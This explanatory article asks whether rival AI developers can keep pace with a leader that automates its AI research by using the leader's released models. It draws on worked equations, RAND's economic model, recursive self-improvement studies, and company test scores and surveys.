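# Can followers keep pace with a self-improving AI leader by automating research with released models?

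## The argument that rivals can automate their research too

Research automation means having AI systems do part of the work of building better AI systems. In 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion". Current uses are more mundane. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. One machine learning researcher there said that AI models could do well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would otherwise have taken hours. An employee of a leading AI company was using internal tools to create about a thousand practice environments, the simulated tasks on which a developer trains its next model by trial and reward.

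The leader is the developer with the most capable model at a given time, whether or not it has released that model. A follower is a developer whose own best model is less capable than the leader's. The leader's researchers get better help from their model, so they finish the next one sooner, and that one helps them even more. If each company could use only its own models, the leader's research would speed up more than a follower's, and the lead would grow by itself. It could grow a lot if AI systems became as good as top scientists, because a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI researcher. By comparison, in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought puts the number of top human researchers behind today's biggest AI advances in the double digits.

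The research speed-up is how many times faster a developer's AI progress runs with AI help than without it. In April 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed, in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast but sped up AI progress as a whole by a factor of only 1.15 or 1.2. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, and better algorithms also depend on experiment compute, the computing power a developer spends on trying out ideas rather than on final training runs or serving customers. Better algorithms in turn account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress, and bigger training runs and more data supply the rest. Greenblatt offered these figures as best guesses, mostly without argument. A speed-up of 1.2 won't put any developer far ahead of its rivals. The worry is that the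 speed-up could grow, and Toner and colleagues found no consensus on whether AI progress will accelerate or level off.

### Amodei's claim and where it comes from

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that in some respects came close to the best American ones at lower cost, and people asked whether American limits on chip exports to China still made sense. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that the limits mattered more than ever. He wrote that making AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, he argued, only the US and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. And because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into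 a durable advantage".

Amodei wrote that it was unclear whether the one-sided world would last, and he called the durable advantage only a possibility. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from the same year, the leading company's business plan is to gain such an advantage. It concentrates on AIs that can speed up AI research, and its rivals are 3 to 9 months behind.

The disagreement is older than language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), explains that leading projects in history have typically been a few months to a few years ahead, but that if progress accelerates, a project that starts just behind might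 still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson had already argued against a similar view in December 2008, in the blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that includes *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve by itself, partly because AIs of different designs could not easily pass on what they had learned. Hanson replied that commercial software makers try hard to match standards, and that leaks and shared sources would limit the inequality between projects. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he still held that powerful technologies rarely stay secret within one project for long. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's summary, pointed to trade as well as leaks, arguing that a small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it because it is more useful when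 used at a larger scale. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

### A follower with GPT-8

Parker Whitfill made a version of this objection to Amodei's claim that doesn't depend on leaks. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. (The names stand for any chain of models.) OpenAI pays for the research at each step, then sells access to GPT-8. A follower that built neither GPT-7 nor GPT-8 uses GPT-8 to build GPT-9. The follower now has the better model and has spent far less on research and development than OpenAI.

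The argument's conclusion goes slightly further than its premises support. OpenAI also has GPT-8, and had it first, so it can start on its own GPT-9 before the follower does. To finish ahead, the follower needs another advantage, such as better researchers, more chips, or good use of the money it saved. Without one, it may still stay close, and that alone would count against the idea that a lead compounds by itself.

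The argument depends heavily on which models a follower can use, and when. A released model is one that outsiders can use, either through a paid service or by downloading it. It is open-weight if anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. An internal model is one that its developer uses but has not released. The access delay is the time between the leader's first internal use of a model and a follower's first use of that model or an equal one.

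Whitfill's chain assumes that OpenAI releases GPT-8 at full strength. If customers get a weakened version, the follower does its research with something closer to GPT-7. The chain also assumes that the release comes soon. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for research before release, and if that research goes fast enough, OpenAI may have GPT-9 before anyone outside the company can use GPT-8. A third assumption is that there are no effective limits on using GPT-8 to build a competitor. Whitfill asked whether anyone had shown that a developer could impose such limits, legally or technically; Anthropic's limits on using Claude to build rival models are one attempt. Finally, the follower needs the compute to run GPT-8 on research, test the resulting ideas and train GPT-9.

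Whitfill and Amodei make different assumptions about compute. In Amodei's scenario, countries with millions of chips lead a rival that lacks them. A Chinese company with full access to GPT-8 but too few chips would have plenty of ideas and little compute to test them on. The objection is therefore weaker than it looks against Amodei's scenario, and it applies more strongly to a race between two well-supplied American companies. In January 2025, though, the shortage was still largely a forecast. Based on reported figures, Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's chip count was within a factor of two or three of the major American companies', and he expected the difference to grow.

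The people who replied to Whitfill mostly disputed the assumption that a developer would release its models promptly and at full strength. A developer could keep its best models for internal use and sell the public a much weaker general model, a very capable model for narrow tasks, or finished products that its AI had made. It could also release its best model but limit how much each customer can run it. If AI research with GPT-8 takes an enormous amount of computation, such a cap would barely affect ordinary users but would keep a rival from using the model to staff a laboratory.

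Most of the researchers Transformer interviewed in 2025 thought that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones, because a company's valuation depends on investors believing in its technical edge. Davidson expected that this incentive to release might reverse once internal systems did most of the research. Even then, one company's secrecy would do little to hold back followers if a competitor sold an equally good model. In April 2026, Greenblatt thought it possible that Anthropic's best public models were better for engineering than OpenAI's internal ones. If so, an outsider with a subscription could get more acceleration from Anthropic's models than OpenAI got from its own unreleased models.

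The answer to secrecy was that someone will probably steal the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief avoids release dates, rationing and terms of use, but still needs chips. It is hard to say how much time this saves. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make its first bomb. Stolen weights are more useful than stolen bomb designs, because a thief with suitable hardware can simply run them, but they also become outdated. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to happen only a little more often than now even if innovation ran 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, since the humans and institutions involved would be much the same. A leader could then develop several generations of models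 between thefts.

### Labour, data and proof that it can be done

A follower can use GPT-8 in quite different ways, and a restriction that stops one of them may leave another wide open.

In Whitfill's scenario, the follower uses the model for research labour. It puts the model in a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and a work loop, and has it write code, run experiments and find bugs. This works only while the follower has access to the model. The limits that hold down Greenblatt's figures also apply, since an extra thousand AI engineers are of little use to a company that can't afford to run their experiments.

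A follower can also train its own model on the released model's answers, which is called distillation. The follower's model keeps what it learned this way after access to the released model ends. Developers do something similar with their own models. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described in 2024 a "staircase of improvement" in which each model helps generate the training data for the next. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and it withholds the full reasoning of its own reasoning models so that competitors can't train on it. Competitors can still use those models to debug their code.

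Followers can also benefit just from knowing that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results, and the method brought large gains in mathematics and coding. Users saw only the final answers, but by January 2025 DeepSeek had R1, which in Amodei's judgement essentially replicated o1, at similar scale and with similar results. Amodei thought that getting to R1 from DeepSeek's earlier model V3 was probably very cheap, because the method was new and small sums still bought huge gains. He expected this to change quickly as everyone spent more.

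We can't tell from this case how much seeing o1 helped by itself, because many companies were finding the same thing and Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models. Still, this sort of knowledge is very hard to contain. A leader that keeps a model entirely internal but publishes one startling test score shows every follower where to look for progress.

### Time behind and distance behind

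Even if the follower gets all of this, whether it is keeping up depends on the measure. Calendar lag is how long after the leader a follower reaches the same capability. The capability gap is how much better the leader's best model is than the follower's at a given moment. A constant lag means a constant gap when progress is steady, but a growing gap when progress accelerates.

Kokotajlo learned this after first getting it wrong. The 2019 essay has a toy model in which research projects discover innovations and choose whether to publish or hoard them. Each project can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the biggest hoard has the most to work with, so it pulls further ahead, even though the other projects together discover more. Kokotajlo added that a three-year lead, in a world changing 10 to 100 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution, would be like a lead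 of 30 to 300 years then, and probably enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

In a later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. He compares the case where everyone hoards all their ideas to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them, which represents the lead in ideas, grows all the way up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public discoveries, which Kokotajlo compares to a strong wind blowing on both cars equally, the distance still grows slightly, but the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

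Both the leader and the follower can use a released model, but only the company that built an internal model can use it. So Whitfill can be right that the follower's research compounds too, and that it never falls more than (say) six months behind, while the leader's advantage on any given day keeps growing because six months brings more progress than it used to. That growing advantage doesn't mean the follower needs longer and longer to catch up.

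Which measure matters depends on how the models are used. Calendar lag matters to a customer who can wait half a year for something cheaper. If two countries use their models to attack each other's computer networks, the gap in capability that day matters, even if the weaker side will have an equal model within months. A reader of the *Review* made a similar point when asking Kokotajlo whether a decisive strategic advantage wouldn't depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called the original model "a bit janky".

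## A leader and a follower in a model, with numbers

Kokotajlo's two cars show that a lead in time and a lead in capability can change in different ways. The few equations below put numbers on both leads and add a follower that can use the leader's models, which the car example lacks. They are only an illustration, and nobody has fitted them to a real pair of companies.

We measure capability in months of unaided progress, meaning the improvement a developer would make in a month with its current staff and compute but no help from AI. The leader's capability is L(t) and the follower's is F(t), where t is the number of months from today. A developer's research speed-up is s(m), where m is the capability of the best model it can use for research. With a speed-up of 1.5, a developer makes a month and a half of progress every month. We assume that both developers have the same staff, compute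 and function s, and that each starts using a better model for research as soon as it can.

The best model the leader can use is its own, so the leader advances at the rate dL/dt = s(L). The follower's rate depends on whose models it uses.

### Own models or the leader's

If the follower has only its own models, then dF/dt = s(F), the same equation as the leader's. A follower that is now where the leader was six months ago will spend the next six months making the progress the leader made in the last six. So F(t) = L(t − 6) at every date, and the calendar lag stays at six months. The capability gap is L(t) − L(t − 6), the leader's gain over its latest six months, and it grows for as long as the leader accelerates, as with the two cars on the ramp.

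Now let the follower use the leader's models after an access delay of d months. The best one it can get at time t is the one the leader had at t − d, so dF/dt = s(L(t − d)). But that was also the leader's own speed d months ago. The follower therefore copies the leader's past speed, although it starts from further back. Adding up its progress since today gives F(t) − F(0) = L(t − d) − L(−d), and subtracting F(t) from L(t) gives

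gap(t) = [L(t) − L(t − d)] + [L(−d) − F(0)]

The first bracket is what the leader gained during the delay. The second is a fixed shortfall, which is how far the follower's own model is today behind the best of the leader's models it can use. With instant access the first bracket is zero, but the gap stays the same because both developers move at the same speed. Whitfill's follower therefore needs some advantage besides access to finish ahead with GPT-9.

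The formula works only if the delay is shorter than the follower's lag. A follower six months behind has no use for a model that reaches it after seven months, since by then it has a better one of its own.

The result changes if s levels off, meaning that beyond some capability a better model no longer increases research speed. Once both developers can use a model above that point, they move equally fast and the gap stops changing. If the follower is using the leader's models, its calendar lag also shrinks for a while, because it is moving at top speed through a range of capability that the leader crossed more slowly. The lag stops shrinking when the follower's own capability passes the point where s levels off. For a follower with only its own models, the gap also stops changing, but the lag stays at six months throughout.

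### Twelve months in numbers

Suppose research speed is s(x) = 2^(x/12), so that it doubles with every 12 units of capability, and the leader is at x = 0 today. Today's leader then has a speed of 1, so a unit of capability is now a month of progress at the leader's present pace instead of a month of unaided progress. A speed below 1 is slower than today's leader.

The leader's equation is dL/dt = 2^(L/12). Moving L to one side and integrating gives

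L(t) = −12 log₂(1 − kt), where k = ln 2 / 12 ≈ 0.0578

The follower is now where the leader was six months ago, at L(−6) = −12 log₂(1.347) = −5.15. The starting gap is therefore 5.2 units, a little under 6 because the leader was slower then. Twelve months from now the leader will be at L(12) = −12 log₂(0.307) = 20.45.

With instant access, the gap is still 5.2. With a three-month delay, the first bracket is L(12) − L(9) = 20.45 − 12.70 = 7.75 and the second is L(−3) − F(0) = −2.77 + 5.15 = 2.38, so the gap is 10.1. With only its own models, the follower reaches L(6) = 7.37, and the gap is 13.1. If the follower's speed-up stays at today's level, perhaps because it never adopts better models for research, it moves at 2^(−5.15/12) = 0.743 units a month all year. It then gains 8.91 units and ends at 3.76, which is 16.7 behind the leader.

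| What the follower uses | Its capability after 12 months | Capability gap | Calendar lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's models at once | 15.3 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Leader's models after three months | 10.3 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Its own models only | 7.4 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| Today's speed-up throughout | 3.8 | 16.7 | 8.6 |

In the second row, the follower's lag in time shrinks while its gap in capability grows. Instant access reduces the capability gap by 7.9 units compared with using only its own models, but a three-month delay eliminates 5.0 units of that reduction. By the end of the year, the leader is improving so fast that it gains more in the last three months than its initial lead.

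These numbers depend on a very aggressive choice of s. Under this formula the leader's capability becomes infinite after 17.3 months, which no real research programme will achieve. Suppose instead that s follows the same curve up to a speed of 2, which the leader reaches after 8.7 months, and then stays there. The gap stops growing at 5.2 units with instant access, 8.4 with a three-month delay and 12.0 if the follower uses only its own models. The calendar lag settles at 2.6, 4.2 and 6.0 months respectively.

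Less compute also slows the follower, whatever model it uses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development by two rival countries, assumes that a developer needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute therefore moves at half the leader's speed when both use the same model. On the original curve, even with instant access, this follower gains only half of the leader's 20.45 units in a year and ends 15.4 units behind. A follower with equal compute and no access at all ends only 13.1 units behind. If the follower with less compute can use only its own models, it needs the full year to reach the leader's starting position, so it ends 20.5 units and 12 months behind.

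A compute shortage could also flatten s itself, if an AI researcher produces more ideas than the follower has the compute to test. How much that matters depends on how far labour can replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from data on four AI companies, but their results were inconclusive.

### Ideas that leak

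So far the follower has used the leader's tools but learned nothing from its results. Gan adds this learning by setting the follower's monthly progress to its own research plus a fixed share δ of the capability gap. The added term represents methods and know-how spreading from the leader, and the follower learns more when the gap is wider. If the leader advances at a steady speed v and the follower's own research runs at a slower speed a, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ. If the leader keeps accelerating, the level at which the gap would settle keeps rising.

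The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, judged that a follower is about six months behind the leader and would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan chose the model's numbers to match these judgements. Catching up takes longer than the lag because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, and must make the remaining progress itself. To fit both judgements, diffusion has to close 10.6% of the gap each month and supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan says the 81% was inferred from this fit, not measured. If the same follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

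*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) offers some evidence that laggards catch up. It reports that AI developers improve more from one model to the next in the capabilities where they are behind. The study can't identify the mechanism, which may be diffusion from stronger rivals or simply that weak scores are easier to raise than strong ones. If rivals' progress were pulling developers along, we would expect a developer of a given strength to release a stronger next model when its rival is stronger, but the study found no evidence of this.

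### RAND's model of economic dominance

The most developed model of this kind is in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), by Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND. Sytsma examines when an early lead in artificial general intelligence becomes a lasting one. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, which could be countries or blocs of countries. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if feedback inside the economy makes its initial lead grow until the follower can't restore the balance soon enough to matter. The term echoes Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" but doesn't imply world domination.

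Sytsma follows the gaps between the two economies, all on a logarithmic scale, so that a gap of 0.7 means about twice as much. T is the gap in technology quality, or how good each side's AI is. D is the gap in deployment, or how widely each side uses it. H is the gap in hardware to run it on, and Y is the gap in income. A fifth gap, in ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, matters when investment responds slowly. The leader begins with a temporary head start of between 3 and 24 months. After that has faded, and as long as neither side is short of hardware, technology and deployment follow two equations, with time in years:

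dT/dt = λ₁T + βD

dD/dt = ρT + λ₂D

Here β is how much a side learns from using its AI widely, and ρ is how strongly better AI encourages wider use. λ₂ is negative in every simulation, because a lead in deployment fades as the other side adopts the technology too. λ₁, the diffusion term, can be positive or negative. At −0.14, a technology gap would halve on its own in about five years. If λ₁ is positive, the gap widens on its own, because better AI helps the leader build still better AI. Sytsma calls any such case an intelligence explosion.

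The gaps close if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and λ₁λ₂ is greater than βρ. The first condition requires leads to fade on average. The second requires them to fade faster than learning and deployment build each other up. Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so either gap alone would halve every three and a half years. Their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09, and the gaps grow even though ideas keep spreading to the follower. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

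When hardware is scarce, it limits how much AI each side can use, and income matters because it pays for more hardware. Let μ measure how strongly an income gap widens the hardware gap, and λ₃ how fast a hardware lead fades. If investment is quick, the gaps can grow when βμ is greater than λ₁(λ₃ + μ), even if the technology and hardware leads would each fade on their own. The leader earns more, buys more chips, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more again. So a chip shortage doesn't necessarily help the follower. If hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but can't prevent it.

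Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gaps between leader and follower closed in about 21% of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The rest were diverging but had not reached that ratio by then. A longer head start made the 100-fold gap more common but did not much change how often the gaps closed.

| Driver of the 100-fold income gap | Simulations | Share |
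|---|---|---|
| Technology gap feeds itself (λ₁ above zero) | 1,942 | 96% |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Development flywheel | 2 | under 1% |

These shares depend heavily on the ranges. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five in eight draws are positive, and a positive λ₁ always leads to divergence in this model. Most of the divergence therefore follows from the assumptions. Comparing simulations by the sign of λ₁ is more informative. Nearly four in five of the roughly 2,500 simulations expected to have a positive λ₁ reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the roughly 1,500 expected to have a negative one.

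The follower could also do less to prevent the 100-fold gap when λ₁ was positive. Sytsma simulated a follower that restricts the leader's access to computing and slows the leader's hardware growth once the leader is five times richer. At medium strength, these restrictions prevented the gap in 6% of cases with a positive λ₁ and 68% of the others.

The outcome therefore depends on whether a technology gap makes itself grow, and the top of the range for λ₁ assumes that only the leader automates its research. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software progress doubles the effective amount of compute every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma then assumes that automating AI research quadruples this rate, that half of software progress matters for technology quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives imitation. That gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.53,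 which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. If the follower automates its research equally well, its rate also quadruples and the difference between the two rates is zero.

A second problem with the figure is that it is a difference between two growth rates, which would widen the technology gap by about half a unit every year. Using it as λ₁ instead widens the gap by half its current size every year. The two rates are equal when the gap is 1, but the second is four times as fast when the gap is 4.

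The two-developer model gives another way to think about λ₁. If each side uses only its own models, the leader is faster by s(L) − s(F), which for a small gap is about the slope of s times the gap. In the worked example, the slope starts at 0.69 a year, higher than any λ₁ that Sytsma tried. If both sides do their research with the same model, the slope no longer contributes to λ₁, and leaking ideas push λ₁ below zero by an unknown amount. Gan's 10.6% a month is about 1.3 a year, enough to outweigh the slope of 0.69. Sytsma's fastest diffusion, based on how quickly ordinary research goes out of date, is 0.30 a year, less than that slope.

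Sytsma presents the results as a map of possible dynamics under idealised conditions, not as a forecast. The model assumes that AI systems do what their operators want and that AI can replace human workers in every task, although an appendix finds that a decisive advantage remains possible without the second assumption. The equations are linear with constant coefficients. If catching up instead became easier as the gap widened, some of the runaway cases would level off at a very large but finite gap. A single rate of diffusion represents trade, investment abroad and people changing jobs. There is no separate equation for a follower that rents the leader's best model by the hour, so Sytsma's model can't be used to estimate the value of that access.

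### How strong the feedback is

If s is flat, the leader's extra capability gives it no extra research speed, and the argument for a runaway lead fails at the first step. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill co-wrote, is the fullest attempt to work out what determines the slope of s. It examines the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating with no increase in human researchers, compute or other outside inputs.

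Automating research isn't enough to make progress accelerate, because ideas may get harder to find. If each improvement makes the next one more difficult, better AI researchers can still produce only slow, steady progress, or progress that keeps slowing. The worked example measures the gap in months of unaided progress, and each of those months brings less improvement if research gets harder, so a gap of 13.1 such months could be a large difference in capability or a modest one. If feedback is too weak to offset the growing difficulty, and nobody adds staff or compute, the leader's growth rate falls. A follower that stays six months behind then gets closer in percentage terms, because the leader's latest six months brought a smaller percentage improvement than the six before.

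Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the feedback by multiplying three links. The first is how much more research effort raises a developer's algorithmic efficiency in the long run, where higher efficiency means needing less computation to train a model of a given capability. This link accounts for diminishing returns. They put it at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. The third link is how much capability the extra efficiency adds, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.

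The paper has almost no evidence on the link from capability back to research effort, so it calculates how strong that link would have to be for progress to sustain itself. If one more point on the index raises research effort by 15%, efficiency eventually rises by about 15%, which is enough to add another point. Above 15%, each round of improvement is bigger than the last. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

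The paper's rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The estimate assumes that AI tools did nothing for engineers' productivity at the start of that period and had quadrupled it by the end, as Anthropic's engineers reported of a later model. A fourfold increase over 16 points works out to 9% a point, so each point gained would bring back a little over half a point. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper. But 9% is an average over a period when the effect was probably rising, so the figure for the latest models could be well above it.

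A second way to estimate the missing link is from spending. A developer can get more research out of AI by using better models or by running more copies, and older studies suggest that one more index point has the same effect as running 15 to 30% more copies. The strength of the link is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI models. At 30%, the developer would have to spend about half of its research budget this way to reach the threshold, while at 15% even the whole budget would fall just short. Companies don't publish that share, and Cunningham and colleagues list it among the numbers they would most like to see.

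In a note for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, Cunningham and Whitfill also say the most uncertain relationship is the effect of capability on algorithmic progress. They describe their calibration as a loose first draft and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even strong feedback may not last. AI could be very good at improving some parts of a training process and little use for others. If two necessary steps each take half the computation, eliminating almost all the computation in one of them can at most double overall efficiency. Some steps also have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which s rises steeply for a while and then flattens. This helps a follower that can get a model from the flat part.

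In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the mathematician Mikhail Burtsev reaches a similar threshold by a different argument and accounts for development time. He compares how much an improvement raises research productivity with how much harder it makes further improvement. If the gain in productivity is larger, improvements amplify each other, but only once the next model is ready. If each improvement leads to twice as much improvement in the next model, and a model takes six months to develop, the effect can at most double every six months, however many researchers the company hires. The two-developer model leaves out this delay, which is one reason its leader pulls ahead so quickly.

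Burtsev also lets improvements pass between developers. Amplification can then occur across the industry even when no single company has enough feedback to sustain it alone, because one company's better model speeds up another's research and some of the gain returns to the first. In one scenario, three laboratories with strong links all benefit. In another, they exchange little, and the gap between them widens as the leader's internal gains build up. Burtsev chose the strength of the links for illustration, so the scenarios don't show which is closer to the real industry. They suggest that selling a model to rivals may also speed up the seller, an effect the simple model leaves out.

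The shape of s and the access delay d have to be measured in real cases, because none of these models determines them. One score for the newest model gives only one point on the curve. To find the shape, researchers have to give the same research to models of different capability, with the same compute, and see how much the results improve near the top. Measuring the delay requires two dates, when the leader first used a model internally and when a follower first used one as good.

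## What each new model added inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A follower that can't get the leader's newest model has to do its research with an older one. Researchers at the leading companies have worked with each model in turn, and the companies have published test scores, staff estimates, usage figures and a few judgements about overall progress. This evidence helps show how much of a disadvantage an older model is, though it is harder to interpret than a controlled comparison.

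### Tests with a fixed goal

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company repeats every time it releases a model. Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

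If the result rose at a steady rate over those 11 months, it grew by about 30% a month. A developer three months behind in April 2026 would then have had a model that could reach about 24 times, and a developer six months behind a model that could reach 11 times. But the rise may well have been uneven. If most of it came with Mythos Preview, a follower just one release behind would have been much worse off.

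Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up. The multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and code that a company's engineers have tuned for months presumably leaves less. The test also measures how fast the code runs, not how fast research goes. It is useful for comparing models with each other and with people on the same job.

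OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for a family of three models, includes scores on a broader test called the "RSI Index". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. OpenAI based the underlying tests on real research tasks, including debugging research systems, speeding up the low-level programs that run on chips, running machine learning experiments and improving another model. Of the three models, Sol is the flagship, Terra costs half as much per token, and Luna costs a fifth as much. GPT-5.5 is the previous generation.

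| Test (score in %) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research debugging | 50.0 | 50.8 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| KernelGen 1P | 29.3 | 22.4 | 49.2 | 61.1 |
| NanoGPT | 2.65 | 1.66 | 14.5 | 9.69 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8 | 29.6 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| RSI Index | 41.7 | 41.9 | 56.3 | 57.9 |

On this index, a developer using GPT-5.5 was 16.2 points behind one using Sol. That gap is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't state how it weights the tests, give a human score or provide a way to convert points into research time. The index isn't a plain average of the four scores, which would be 30 for GPT-5.5 and 47 for Sol. Luna did worse than GPT-5.5 on three of the four tests but has a slightly higher index, so either the fourth, debugging, has a large weight or the index includes tests that the announcement doesn't list. OpenAI did conclude from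 its safety testing that none of the three new models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Terra scored within two points of Sol on the index and beat it on two of the four tests. If OpenAI had sold Terra and kept Sol for its own researchers, it would have given rivals nearly all of the advantage that the index measures. To hold them back by a generation, it could have sold them nothing better than Luna. A company that wants to protect its research lead by releasing a weaker model therefore has to release a much weaker one, which is harder to sell.

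### Deciding what to try next

These tests come with a goal and a score, but researchers spend much of their time without either. Anthropic has tried to measure how well its models handle this open-ended work too. It looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as working out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments where the researcher took an unhelpful direction before the session got back on track. It then showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had suggested the better step.

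The judge preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments where the human had erred, so these percentages don't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments where the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

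If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time after a bad human choice and about 20% after a good one, it would win half of all decisions only if more than two-thirds of the researchers' choices were bad, which seems unlikely at a leading AI company. The judge also knew where the human's choice had led but had to guess where the model's would have led.

A follower that had Opus 4.5 instead of Mythos Preview would have scored 13 percentage points lower on a test of when to distrust a researcher's plan. The better judgment could be worth having as a second opinion, because abandoning even one dead end can save days, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 3 and 52.

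Claude does far better when people choose the problem and how to score it. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best results they could expect. A team of Claude agents designed all its own experiments and recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so some of that 97% may have been specific to the test.

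More recent models still struggle with judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR on abilities that matter to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models by reward most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It can't quickly check whether a research direction is a good one. For now, a follower with last year's model loses little on this part of the work, because the newest model is also weak at it.

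### What researchers report and what companies count

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's wording or their own biases, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

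These estimates go wrong because researchers have to compare a real week with an imagined one. One Anthropic employee had written no code by hand for about five months, which probably makes it harder to remember how long the work used to take. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% estimate relies on the same kind of self-report.

The survey question compared Mythos Preview with no AI at all, but a follower would be choosing between Mythos Preview and the model before it. Even a correct answer wouldn't measure that difference. If the earlier model already made researchers 3 times as productive, losing Mythos Preview would reduce their output by a quarter.

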